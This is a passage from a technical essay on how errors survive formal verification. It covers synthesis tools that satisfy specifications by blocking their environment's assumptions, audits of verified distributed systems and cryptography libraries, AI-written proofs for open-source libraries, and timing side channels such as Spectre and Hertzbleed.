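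However, a mutation can survive even when the specification is missing nothing. Some mutations leave the design's behavior unchanged, so no property should fail. Others change behavior that nobody cares about. If a mutation delays every acknowledgment by two steps, G(request → F acknowledge) still holds, and only someone who knows what the controller is for can say whether two steps matter. Mutation coverage also takes more computation than changing parts of the formula, because each mutation requires new checks and a chip has far more parts to change.

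### Systems that break their own assumptions

The checks so far examine an existing design, but in reactive synthesis a machine builds the design from the specification, for example a controller that must keep responding to its surroundings. The specification usually has the form "if the environment satisfies these assumptions, the system satisfies these guarantees". A system can therefore meet it by preventing the environment from satisfying the assumptions. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a football coach who promises the owners a win if no player gets injured, and then injures a player in the last few minutes.

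Their worked example is a small one about requests and grants:

```
Assumptions:  Requests arrive infinitely often.
              After a request, no other arrives until there is a grant.
Guarantee:    A grant follows every request in the next step.
```

A system that never grants anything meets this specification. After a request arrives, the environment either sends another without having received a grant, which breaks the second assumption, or stops sending requests, which breaks the first. Either way, the "if" part is false, so the specification holds.

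Many synthesis tools work with GR(1), a restricted kind of temporal specification for which synthesis is relatively fast. They read "if ... then" more strictly, so a system may not violate a step-by-step guarantee as long as the environment still keeps its own step-by-step assumptions. This rules out the system that never grants, because it misses the deadline before the environment has broken any of those assumptions. But Bloem and colleagues show that if the guarantee requires a grant only "eventually" instead of "in the next step", there is no deadline to miss, and a system can again satisfy the specification by refusing all grants.

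Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, found this behavior in the output of slugs, a GR(1) synthesis tool. In their example, two robots share a maze with two rows of three cells, where walls force all traffic between the rows through the middle column. The first robot has to keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. The specification assumes that the second robot keeps visiting the lower left and upper right corners. This assumption guarantees that the second robot will always clear the passage eventually, so the first can reach both of its corners by waiting for the passage to clear.

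The strategy that slugs produced was different. If the second robot moved to the upper row, the first one drove into the lower left corner and stayed there forever. If the second robot did not move at the start, the first one parked in the middle passage. In both cases the second robot could no longer reach its corners, so the assumption failed and the first robot, which never completed its own rounds, had no further obligations.

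Majumdar and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger mazes. In all five sizes the standard algorithm returned a strategy that blocked the other robot. They then let the second robot move two cells at a time and jump over the first, which made blocking impossible, and ran the same algorithm again. They also wrote a new algorithm that rules out blocking strategies. The table shows the size of each strategy in states:

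| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard algorithm, blocking possible | Standard algorithm, blocking impossible | New algorithm, blocking possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 | 35 | 46 |
| 3 × 10 | 34 | 1,119 | 1,401 |
| 3 × 20 | 64 | 3,926 | 5,799 |
| 25 × 2 | 94 | 744 | 2,144 |
| 63 × 2 | 397 | 4,938 | 14,259 |

Blocking takes far fewer states than doing the job, which helps explain why a search that isn't designed to avoid it may find it. Five mazes that researchers built around the problem cannot show how common it is in practice, although Majumdar and colleagues write that synthesis tools regularly produce such strategies. The problem did not appear in the three example specifications that come with slugs. They contain no assumption that something must eventually happen, and both algorithms returned the same strategy for the ones that can be satisfied.

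The new algorithm requires that after any finite sequence of moves, the environment still has some way to fulfill its assumptions. This requirement cannot be added to the specification as another GR(1) formula, because it concerns which continuations remain possible and not what happens in a single run. In the maze with 20 rows, the new algorithm took 201 seconds, compared with 21 for the standard one. Its guarantee also depends on the model of the environment. For example, the second robot might have to return to the lower left to recharge before it can go to the upper right. If the model omits the battery, the strategy may leave open only a path that the robot cannot take.

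Engineers can also look for the problem before synthesis. They call a specification well-separated if the system cannot force the environment to break its assumptions. One test swaps the roles and checks whether the environment could satisfy its assumptions against every possible system. Bloem and colleagues consider this condition rather strong, since it rejects specifications in which the environment needs only a little cooperation, such as the maze. *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) describes the lack of separation as a known quality issue. It presents faster ways to detect it and a synthesis method whose controllers never prevent any assumption from holding, even where the specification would let them. In 2025, researchers published more heuristics for speeding up analyses of GR(1) specifications, including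 the check for well-separation.

Sometimes the environment breaks an assumption without the system causing it to. In another example from Bloem and colleagues, a flight control system has to work correctly as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 arrive, the specification no longer requires anything, and a synthesized system may stop serving planes altogether, even though people would want it to serve as many as it can. Bloem and colleagues reviewed methods for this problem and for the blocking problem, and concluded that each failed to meet at least one reasonable goal.

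### Building systems that satisfy a specification less trivially

A synthesized system can ignore its input even if it does not interfere with its environment. Suppose two clients share a printer, and the specification requires that every request eventually be granted and that the two clients never hold grants at the same time. The smallest solution alternates grants between the clients, whether or not either has made a request. It satisfies the specification vacuously with respect to both clients' requests.

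*Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications* treats vacuity as a defect of the specification alone, so a tool can detect some redundancy before any system exists. The tool checks whether any behavior satisfies all the other requirements but violates the one in question. If none does, that requirement adds nothing, and its author may have intended something stronger. The printer specification would pass this test, because each of its three requirements excludes something the others allow. The test would not detect the vacuity of the alternating solution, which comes from the choice of system.

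Researchers therefore added interesting witnesses to the synthesis problem in a tool called PARTY. The system must satisfy the specification in every run and, for each strengthened version, have at least one run that violates it. For the printer, there must be a run in which grants to the first client eventually stop, which the specification permits only if that client's requests stop too. The tool can then repeat the process to look for a system with more interesting witnesses, until the user decides to stop. Some specifications allow an endless series of larger and less vacuous systems, and others have several best solutions with different witnesses, so the search doesn't always find a single most meaningful system.

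The researchers could not directly measure whether the results were closer to what users wanted, so they took three complete specifications for arbiters, which are circuits that share a resource between clients, and deleted some requirements from each. Ordinary synthesis from the incomplete versions produced systems that gave unnecessary grants. The new method produced a system that satisfied the complete specification in all three cases, after three rounds, four rounds and one round. These results are encouraging, but the test favored the method. In one case the deleted requirements explicitly prohibited unnecessary grants, which a search for less vacuous systems tends to remove anyway. A deleted requirement that the first client take priority over the second would have been much harder to recover, because nothing in the remaining text would suggest it.

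### Specifications that pass every check

All these methods compare a specification with a design, with a changed version of itself or with its own assumptions. None of them uses the intended meaning, so a specification that makes a substantive but wrong demand can pass them all. Suppose someone who wants a list in ascending order specifies a permutation of the input in which each item is no smaller than the next. A routine that meets this specification turns [3, 1, 2] into [3, 2, 1], and its output is wrong for every list that contains at least two different numbers. The specification still passes the checks. Its precondition is not contradictory, and the comparison between items affects the result. Mutation finds no gap because a list of numbers has only one descending order, so any change to the routine's output violates the specification.

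An interesting witness would help here, because anyone who looked at [3, 2, 1] would see the mistake. But a witness comes from the model, so it can contain only what the designers included. For the warning station at Thule, a model checker could have shown a run in which missiles approached, the radar received their echoes and the alarm sounded. The designers had not thought of the rising moon, so their model would have had no run in which the echoes came from the moon.

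## Bug audits of formally verified software

An audit examines a finished system, while vacuity checks and mutation work on formal texts and models. Auditors read the system's code and specification, run it on unusual inputs and trace each failure to its source. If the system has a proof, the audit can show which errors remained despite it and where they were.

### Three distributed systems

In a distributed system, several servers keep copies of the same data and have to agree on it even when messages disappear or a server crashes. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang et al., 2017) audited three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. IronFleet and Verdi make a group of servers act like a single one, using the MultiPaxos and Raft protocols respectively. Chapar stores data so that anyone who sees the effect of an event should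 also be able to see its cause.

The search took more than eight months. The researchers read code and specifications, wrote tests and built a fuzzer, a tool that generates unusual inputs and conditions. Their fuzzer duplicated network packets, interrupted disk writes and produced spurious operating system errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They also looked for bugs known from unverified systems.

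"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs. Two were in specifications (one of these in a test client), three in verification tools and eleven in the shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and the disk. None were in the protocols, which are notoriously hard to implement correctly.

One of the shim bugs could make a Verdi server lose data. The server kept a log of operations on disk, and after every 1,000 events it saved a snapshot of its state to replace the previous snapshot and the log. But it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost the saved state. The verified code relied on the shim to restore the state correctly after a crash.

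All eleven shim bugs were mismatches of this kind between what the verified code expected and what the shim did. Whether to blame the assumption or the code is partly subjective. For example, Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which may drop or duplicate packets. The developers replied that the guarantee holds if the network has the properties in their model, and suggested replacing UDP or adding acknowledgments.

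One crash happened in code that Coq had generated from a verified function. The function listed the log entries that a slow server had missed, calling itself for each entry, and it ran out of stack memory when the server was more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not cover limits on stack memory, just as the old proofs of binary search did not cover limits on the size of integers.

### A guarantee that IronFleet's specification lacked

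IronFleet's server correctly recognized duplicate requests, but its specification did not require it to. Duplicates occur because a client that gets no reply sends its request again, and because a network can deliver the same packet twice. If the server executes "add one to the counter" and then its duplicate, the counter goes up by two instead of one. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the duplicate check by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. They also proved, from the specification alone, that a single operation could leave the counter in any state.

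The altered server is a surviving mutation, meaning a code change that still passes verification. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that looks for such mutations by disabling random pieces of code. It needed an average of 18 attempts to find the gap when told to change one function, 377 for another and 8,015 for a third.

IronFleet's developers agreed that the guarantee was missing but did not consider this a bug. They had known about the omission and did not think the guarantee was part of linearizability, the consistency property they had set out to prove. An application could also filter out duplicates itself. The developers added a comment to the source code to make this clear. Fonseca and colleagues still count the omission as a bug, because programmers who use such a library generally expect it to execute each request exactly once.

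### Verifiers that accepted everything

The tool bugs were cruder. IronFleet came with a 64-bit prover and 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed on startup. The build tool read the verifier's output only as far as the error count, which was zero because the prover had not checked anything, and never reached the line about the crash. It therefore accepted every program, including ones that asserted "false". In another case, interrupting the verifier made it report that there were no errors.

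The two bugs that made tools accept unverified programs were outside the part that reasons about proofs, and asking the verifier to prove "false" would have exposed the first at once. Fuzzing has since found other flaws. *Crash-free Deductive Verifiers* (2026) describes a search for inputs that crash verification tools, which found bugs in VerCors, Dafny, VeriFast and Viper. Crashes can matter, since IronFleet's build tool treated one as a success. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports fifty bugs in Frama-C, a toolset for analyzing C programs, and several in commercial tools that check whether a hardware design matches a C program. Companies rely on those commercial tools when they approve a design. These findings are consistent with Computer Things' view that prover bugs rarely cause failures, since a bug in a verifier does harm only if it affects a proof that someone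 runs.

### Comparison with unverified systems

Fonseca and colleagues also sampled 555 bugs that users and developers had reported over one year in four unverified systems (LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra). Twelve were protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. The researchers attribute the absence of such bugs in the verified systems to redundancy, because a verified component can violate a verified property only if its developers make a mistake in the program and a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier.

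This is good evidence that the proofs worked, although protocol bugs were only about 2% of the sample. Storage on individual servers accounted for 230 bugs and management tools for 160. The verified prototypes lacked many of the features where these bugs occur.

Fonseca and colleagues decline to compare bug totals for the verified and unverified systems, because the unverified systems had large teams, many more features and a great many users, and their bugs came from public reports instead of a dedicated search. They also warn that their sample of three systems and 16 bugs is small, and that they may have missed bugs elsewhere because they concentrated on source code and specifications.

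### A compiler and a compression library

In an earlier study, from 2011, Yang and colleagues tested 11 C compilers using Csmith, a generator of random C programs. One was CompCert, which has a proof that the programs it produces behave like their source code. According to Fonseca and colleagues, the study found more than 325 bugs, only two of them in CompCert. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, reports that none were in CompCert's verified optimization passes, but there were bugs in its unverified front end, the part that first reads the source code. The comparison is fairer than most because every compiler was tested with the same generator, though the compilers differed in size and in how much they optimized.

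The same blog post describes a similar experiment from April 2026 on lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library that ten AI agents had written and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than 1 gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data. The blogger removed all theorems and documentation so that the AI agent testing the code would not know it was verified, then asked the agent to find bugs. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, while other tools checked for memory errors.

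After 105,823,818 executions it had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it did find one in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. On a 64-bit machine, this sum wraps around when n is close to 2⁶⁴:

```
Requested:  18,446,744,073,709,551,615 bytes
Reserved:   23 bytes
```

The program then writes past the end of those 23 bytes. A 156-byte ZIP file can cause this by declaring an enormous size in its header. Every version of Lean 4 up to that point had the bug.

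The agent also found a denial-of-service vulnerability in lean-zip's ZIP archive reader, which had no theorems about it. The reader used the size declared in the header without checking it, so an attacker could make the program run out of memory and crash with a tiny file whose header declared a size of several exabytes. The ordinary unzip program first compares the declared size with the size of the file.

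The experiment was well suited to finding crashes, but it would have missed wrong results that caused no crash. It also could not find errors in the theorems, because the blogger had deleted the theorems beforehand. The round-trip theorem is a weak specification by itself. It would hold for a "compressor" and a "decompressor" that both return their input unchanged, even though such a pair would save no space and could not read files compressed by other programs. Lean-zip also has proofs about the compression format, so its specification as a whole is stronger.

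### Whether a missing specification is a specification error

kirancodes.me calls the archive bug "a missing specification". In terms of allowed and acceptable answers, this makes sense. A component with no theorems has a specification that allows every program, which is the weakest one possible.

But by that standard every bug in ordinary unverified software is a specification error, so the category no longer distinguishes one kind of bug from another. It would also make formal methods look bad because of bugs in code they were never applied to. If a team verifies only half of a program, the bugs in the other half were there before, and verification did not move them there.

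A more useful way to classify these bugs is by what people were told about the software. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants to abolish the phrase "formally verified software" and have developers name the properties they verified and the program that has them. If lean-zip's developers claim only that compression and decompression are correct, the archive bug is an ordinary bug in unverified code. If they claim that the whole library is correct, the specification for that claim is incomplete. IronFleet's missing guarantee is closer to a specification error under either kind of claim, because it concerned the component that the developers had specified, and users would have expected it.

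Partial specifications can still be valuable. In *We have proof automation now* (2026), ImperialViolet describes a Zstandard decompressor written in Lean. Language models proved four properties of the tables that the decompressor builds, such as that each table has the right size. These properties don't establish that the decompressor returns the right data, but a fast decoding loop depends on them, and in most languages they would be stated only in comments that no tool checks.

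### Errors in verified cryptography

In the systems audited in 2017, most bugs were next to the verified code. A dispute in 2026 concerned the specifications themselves. Cryspen had advertised libcrux, its Rust cryptographic library, as formally verified. In February, the auditing firm Symbolic Software began publishing its criticism with *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026). *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), from the same firm, lists thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs.

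The simplest of the four concerns ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on secret keys that is meant to withstand quantum computers. To save space, ML-KEM compresses numbers to d bits and later expands them again. Expanding a number y means multiplying it by 3,329, dividing by 2ᵈ and rounding to the nearest whole number. A program can round by adding half the divisor before it divides and then dropping the remainder:

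```
Standard:       (3329 × y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d
Specification:  (3329 × y + 1664) / 2^d
```

The number 1,664 is half of 3,329, rounded down, and belongs in the compression formula, which divides by 3,329. With d = 1 and y = 0, the standard gives 0 and the specification gives 832. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reports that the formulas disagree on every input for all five values of d it lists. This is true for four of the values, but for d = 11 the formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs, including zero.

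Cryspen's program used the right formula, so a proof that it met this specification should have failed and alerted the developers. According to Symbolic Software, the default build settings made the prover accept the relevant files without checking them, and the error had been there since August 2024. Another ML-KEM specification left out an encryption step, though the program was again correct. A lemma stated that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, fit into a single bit. The remaining error, a wrong specification of multiplication in the signature standard ML-DSA, undermined proofs that used it as an axiom.

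Symbolic Software wrote its February post in answer to Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), Bhargavan had acknowledged two bugs in unverified parts of libcrux but added, "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code". If "code" means the program, the two wrong ML-KEM formulas don't refute this, but they do undermine the assurance that users thought they had. Bhargavan also wrote that every change must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it, but Symbolic Software found no automated job that ran the slow proofs. Both firms have a commercial interest in the argument, but anyone can check the rounding formula by hand. Asked later about security notices, Bhargavan told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories" (quoted in flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto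 Flaw*).

Bhargavan also describes the longer record of HACL\*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified code that Firefox and Linux use. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in the roughly 1,800 lines of unverified C that connect the library to different platforms. Bhargavan adds that Cryspen does not prove that the compiled libcrux program is free of timing leaks, and that users have to trust the compilers and translation tools.

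One of those tools, hax, translates Rust into the language in which Cryspen writes its proofs. By April, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) had counted sixteen vulnerabilities across six projects. Kobeissi argues that some steps of the hax translation distort properties that matter for security. If so, the proof is about a slightly different program. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library as in Cryspen's, but the two projects differed in how well they documented the limits of their proofs and whether they ran the proofs automatically.

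Developers of blockchain software also face the question of whether a proof about a model applies to the real program. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a Rocq proof that every transaction a network accepts can pay at least its processing fee when the network executes it. The proof took four person-weeks in 2025 and is about a model of the system. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that such a proof applies to the real program only if someone justifies the connection. They work for Runtime Verification, which verifies smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. As a partial check that takes little effort, they suggest running the model and the program on the same random inputs and comparing the results. The Ethereum Foundation has commented on proofs about SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence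 that a program ran correctly. It lists the trusted computing base, the components that the proofs assume are correct, which includes the tools that translate the system into Lean. Auditors can use such lists to decide where to look, but the lists do not show how many errors are there.

### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem published a much larger project, in which the language model Claude proved properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents such proofs as a defense now that AI can easily find and exploit bugs. The libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz project and already had fuzz tests, small programs that pass generated inputs to some of a library's functions. The researchers turned these tests into specifications, Claude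 wrote the proofs and Rocq checked them.

The project proved the following for 239 test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026):

```
Assumptions:  The input is smaller than 64 MB.
              The program is single-threaded and statically linked.
              It has a fixed amount of memory.
              RISC-V and Linux behave as in the model.
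Guarantee:    The program exits normally, with no crash,
              memory-safety error or failed assertion.
```

Most laptops and phones use processors other than RISC-V, for which a compiler produces different machine code, so the proofs do not directly cover the versions of the libraries on those devices. They also do not cover functions that no test calls. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) also lists problems with threads, dynamic linking and misbehaving hardware as exclusions.

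The guarantee also doesn't require the libraries to return correct results, except where a test contains an assertion about them. An image library that turned every photograph into a black rectangle could satisfy it. The researchers chose this property because attackers commonly exploit memory errors, and because a specification that applies to any program is easier to get right than separate descriptions of what each of the 123 libraries should do.

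The result is more trustworthy because the specifications came from tests that people had written for another purpose, so Claude could not make its task easier by choosing a weaker property. The proofs are also about compiled programs, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Keles points out that one still has to trust the models of the processor and of Linux, which are large and need validation too.

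OpenNET reports that, while working on the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat. Fuzzing and the proofs used largely the same definition of failure, so they differed mostly in how many inputs they covered. Because Claude fixed the bugs it found, some proofs apply to a repaired version of a library rather than the one people had been using. Anthropic also published specifications for programs it could not verify, so the count of 123 libraries includes only those with successful proofs.

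For a separate part of the project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of the language. The researchers then compared it with the standard interpreter on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, leaving roughly 850 differences, all of them known edge cases according to OpenNET. This comparison helps validate the formal description.

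In November, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, went beyond proving the absence of crashes. Their AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the Signal protocol's main implementation, such as forward secrecy, which protects old messages if someone later steals a key. The 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor semantics that people have to trust. Those lines are 0.4% of the proof's length but would fill 520 pages at 50 lines a page.

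### Where the bugs were

| Study | System | Bugs found | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fonseca and colleagues | IronFleet | 4 | 1 in the specification, 3 in verification tools |
| Fonseca and colleagues | Verdi | 8 | 8 in the shim layer or its runtime |
| Fonseca and colleagues | Chapar | 4 | 3 in the shim layer, 1 in a test client's assertion |
| Yang and colleagues | CompCert | 2 | unverified front end |
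| kirancodes.me | lean-zip | 2 | 1 in the Lean runtime, 1 in the archive reader |
| Kobeissi | libcrux and hpke-rs | 13 | 9 in unverified code, 4 in specifications and proofs |
| Bhargavan | HACL\* | several | specifications (twice), more often unverified C |
| OpenNET | 123 libraries | hundreds | the libraries' own code, before the proofs succeeded |

The six rows with exact numbers add up to 33 bugs, 24 of which were in unverified code or a runtime. Formalization probably did not cause most of these 24, which were in code the proofs did not cover. For example, an unverified version of Verdi would also have needed code to save its snapshots, which could have had the same bug.

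The other nine bugs were in specifications, proofs and verification tools. They exist only because somebody used formal methods, so they are the better candidates for relocated errors. Several did no direct harm. Neither specification bug in the distributed systems made a server misbehave, and the program was correct in both ML-KEM cases. But with these errors in place, a later mistake in the program might have gone unnoticed.

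These studies don't show what share of verified programs have a faulty specification. Most examined one or a few systems that researchers found interesting, not a random sample, and bug rates have no obvious unit. For example, the three distributed systems average 0.15 bugs per thousand lines over about 108,000 lines of code. But nearly all the bugs were in connecting parts that typically had a few hundred lines, so the average describes neither those parts nor the verified code.

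The severity of a "bug" also varies. Kobeissi's thirteen bugs include a wrong constant in a formula that no program ran and a counter overflow that could let an attacker forge messages.

Running many tests doesn't solve the problem. Fuzzing lean-zip with 105.8 million inputs found no memory errors in its own code. If those inputs had been independent random samples of what users supply, the chance of such an error would be below about 3 in 100 million per input, with 95% confidence. But a fuzzer generates inputs by altering earlier ones, so they aren't independent, and an attacker needs only one input that triggers an error.

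Two independent audits of the same system would be more informative. Suppose one team finds 10 bugs and another finds 8, with 4 on both lists. The second team found 40% of the bugs that the first team found, so its 8 bugs may be about 40% of all the bugs in the system. That would put the total at about 20, including 6 that neither team found. The true total would probably be higher, because some bugs are hard for everyone to find.

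## Attacks through timing and other behavior the specification leaves out

A specification usually relates a program's outputs to its inputs. Running the program also takes time, fills caches (small, fast memories for recently used data) and draws power, all of which can depend on the data. If some of the data is secret, someone who measures these effects may learn it, even if the program meets its specification on every input. Engineers call such an effect a side channel if it reveals information and is absent from the model used in the proof. Most bugs that auditors found in verified systems were in the surrounding unverified code, but verified code can itself have side channels.

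### A password comparison

Suppose a program compares a guess with a stored password of eight lowercase letters:

```
for i = 1 to 8:
    if guess[i] ≠ password[i], return "wrong"
return "right"
```

The program meets its specification, which requires the answer "right" if the guess equals the password and "wrong" otherwise. Someone who sees only the answers may have to try all 26⁸ (about 209 billion) possible passwords.

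But the program stops at the first wrong letter, so it takes slightly longer when more letters at the start of the guess are correct. Someone who can measure the difference needs at most 26 guesses for each letter in turn, or 26 × 8 = 208 in total. Real measurements are noisy, but even if each guess needed 1,000 repetitions, the total would be about a millionth of 209 billion.

A safer version compares all eight letters before it answers. It meets the same specification, which is too weak to rule out the version that stops early.

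### Noninterference

A stronger specification has to mention secrets and observers. Noninterference means that secrets do not affect what an observer sees. Let s and t be two starting states of the same program, and let "view" be everything the observer sees during a run:

```
If s and t differ only in their secrets, then view(s) = view(t).
```

No useful password check satisfies this requirement exactly, because the answer depends on the password. The requirement needs an exception for the answer. If two passwords produce the same answer to a guess, they must also produce the same view. If the view contains only the answer, both versions of the program pass. If it also contains the running time, the version that stops early fails. For example, the guess "aaaaaaaa" is wrong for both "abcdefgh" and "zbcdefgh", but that version takes longer to reject it when the password is "abcdefgh".

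The guarantee therefore depends on what the observer can see. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of attackers: those who time a whole program, sometimes over a network; those who share the hardware and can probe its caches; and those who monitor the program continuously. A program can be secure against someone who measures only its total running time and still leak secrets to someone who shares its cache.

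### Why refinement can destroy secrecy

Engineers often verify a large system in stages, from an abstract specification down to the code. At each stage they prove refinement, which means that the more detailed version does only what the more abstract version allows. Refinement preserves any requirement on individual runs, such as "the output is in ascending order", because every run of the detailed version is also a run that the abstract version allows.

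Noninterference compares two runs, and refinement can introduce a difference between them. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, give the example of a random-number generator whose specification allows it to return any integer. With numbers from 0 to 9, it might look like this:

```
Secret:                  3         7
Specification allows:    0 to 9    0 to 9
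Program returns:         3         7
```

The specification allows the same set of outputs for every secret, so it doesn't require the output to depend on the secret. A program that returns the secret is still a correct refinement, because each of its outputs is in the allowed range.

Buckley and colleagues work on seL4, the verified operating system kernel. Its developers had already proved that secrets do not leak through storage channels, which pass information through stored values. They avoided the refinement problem by making everything observable deterministic in the specification, so that the program had no choices that could depend on a secret. This does not work for timing, which depends on the exact sequence of memory accesses and on details of the processor, many of which manufacturers deliberately leave unspecified so that they can keep improving it.

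### Constant-time programming and compilers

After timing attacks on cryptographic libraries, programmers adopted rules known as constant-time programming. As Reineke summarizes them, a program must not branch on a secret, use a secret to choose a memory address, or pass a secret to an instruction whose running time varies with its inputs. The program's running time may still depend on public data, such as the length of a message.

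Each rule addresses a hardware effect. Different branches may contain different instructions, which can take different amounts of time. Reading data from a cache takes a few cycles, but reading it from main memory may take hundreds, so timing can reveal which addresses a program has used. If the cache stores memory in blocks of 32 bytes, an attacker may learn all of a secret address except its last five bits. Some arithmetic is also faster for certain values. In an example processor that Reineke describes, a division takes 32 cycles, but only one if the divisor is 0 or 1.

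Constant-time programming rules assume that an observer sees not only a program's results but also its branches, the memory addresses it uses and the inputs to its variable-time instructions. This model is simple enough that a tool can prove automatically that a program follows the rules. One such tool, CT-Verif, combines two copies of a program that have the same public data but may have different secrets, and checks that an observer would see the same thing from both.

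An ordinary compiler can then undo the programmer's work, because it has to preserve a program's results but not its timing. For example, it may change the safer password comparison to stop at the first wrong letter. *Breaking Bad* (2024) reports that compilers introduced leaks in five of the eight cryptographic libraries it examined. In one of the five, developers had formally verified that the source code was free of such leaks. Some compilers had added early exits from loops, and others had put back branches that programmers had replaced with arithmetic.

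The proof about the source code was still valid, but nobody had shown that the compiled program had the same branches and memory accesses. Researchers have extended the analysis to compiled programs and built compilers proven to preserve constant-time behavior. According to *Breaking Bad*, however, these compilers support fewer processors and features than general-purpose ones and produce slower programs.

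### Spectre and Hertzbleed

The Spectre attacks, made public in 2018, showed that even a compiled program that follows all the rules can leak data. In speculative execution, a processor saves time by predicting which way a branch will go and running ahead. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces of the extra work remain in the cache.

Reineke gives the example of a program that checks that an index is within the bounds of a list, reads the item at that index and uses the item as an address. When its instructions run one at a time, the program never reads past the end of the list. But a processor that wrongly predicts that the check will succeed may briefly read secret data past the end, and using that data as an address leaves a trace in the cache that depends on the data.

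Under the original constant-time model, only instructions on the program's correct path could leak information. Researchers therefore added mispredicted paths to the model and defined speculative versions of noninterference and constant-time behavior. Several tools now check programs for these properties, but Reineke notes that tools based on symbolic execution, which explores a program's paths using symbols instead of actual inputs, do not scale well to large programs.

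Modern processors adjust their clock frequency according to how much power they use, which depends on the data they process. *Hertzbleed*, a 2022 paper by Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues, showed that differences in power can therefore become differences in running time on Intel and AMD processors, even if the processor never guesses wrong about which instructions to run next. Two runs with the same instructions, branches and addresses may take the same number of cycles but different amounts of time. The paper describes an attack that recovers the full key over a network from constant-time implementations of SIKE, a key-agreement method that was meant to withstand quantum computers. According to the researchers' website, *Hertzbleed Attack*, Intel's security advisory lists all Intel processors as affected, and AMD's lists several AMD processors.

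This leak is harder to add to the model. Treating every number that a program computes with as visible to the observer would rule out ordinary encryption, which has to compute with the key. A more useful model has to describe how power use depends on the data. Researchers have built one for Ibex, a small open-source processor, and used it to prove security against attackers who measure power. Applying it to Hertzbleed would also require a model of how the processor changes its frequency.

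### Contracts between hardware and software

A processor's instruction set architecture, the official description of what each instruction does, leaves out timing, so programmers could not have learned about these leaks from it. *Systematic Assessment of Cache Timing Vulnerabilities on RISC-V Processors* (2025) tested three commercial processors that share the RISC-V instruction set. Of the vulnerabilities in its benchmark, 65.9% were present on all three processors, 27.3% on one or two, and 6.8% on none. Because some vulnerabilities vary between processors with the same instruction set, knowing the instruction set is not enough to know whether a program is safe.

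Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2020), in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation*, proposed a framework for contracts between hardware and software. A leakage contract lists what each instruction may reveal, and it divides the proof into two parts:

```
Program:    only secrets differ   →  same listed leaks
Processor:  same listed leaks     →  same view for the attacker
Together:   only secrets differ   →  same view for the attacker
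```

Programmers can then prove the first line without knowing how the processor works inside, and hardware designers can prove the second without knowing which programs people will run.

A contract that lists fewer leaks is stricter for the processor and looser for the programmer. On Reineke's example processor, a contract that lists only the number being divided is wrong, because dividing 0 by 0 takes 1 cycle and dividing 0 by 42 takes 32 cycles. A contract that lists the whole divisor is correct but stricter for the programmer than necessary, since the timing reveals only whether the divisor is 0 or 1. It forbids dividing by a secret that is always at least 2, even though this is safe.

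Researchers have proved that small open-source processors such as DarkRISCV, Sodor and Ibex satisfy contracts. *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024) extended such proofs to a simple processor that executes instructions out of order. Reineke writes that current methods do not scale to complex commercial processors, whose designs are also usually secret.

Researchers can still test commercial processors by running a program on two inputs that should look the same under the contract and checking whether an attacker could distinguish them. These tests have found previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors. Arm, Intel and the RISC-V organization now specify instructions whose timing should not depend on the data they process. But these guarantees do not rule out timing differences caused by speculative execution, and Reineke considers it an open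 problem to express the guarantees precisely as contracts.

### Time protection in seL4

seL4's proof of confidentiality assumes that the hardware model captures all relevant information channels, but the project's *What the Proofs Assume* says of this assumption, "We know this not to be the case." The proof covers storage channels in the kernel but not timing channels.

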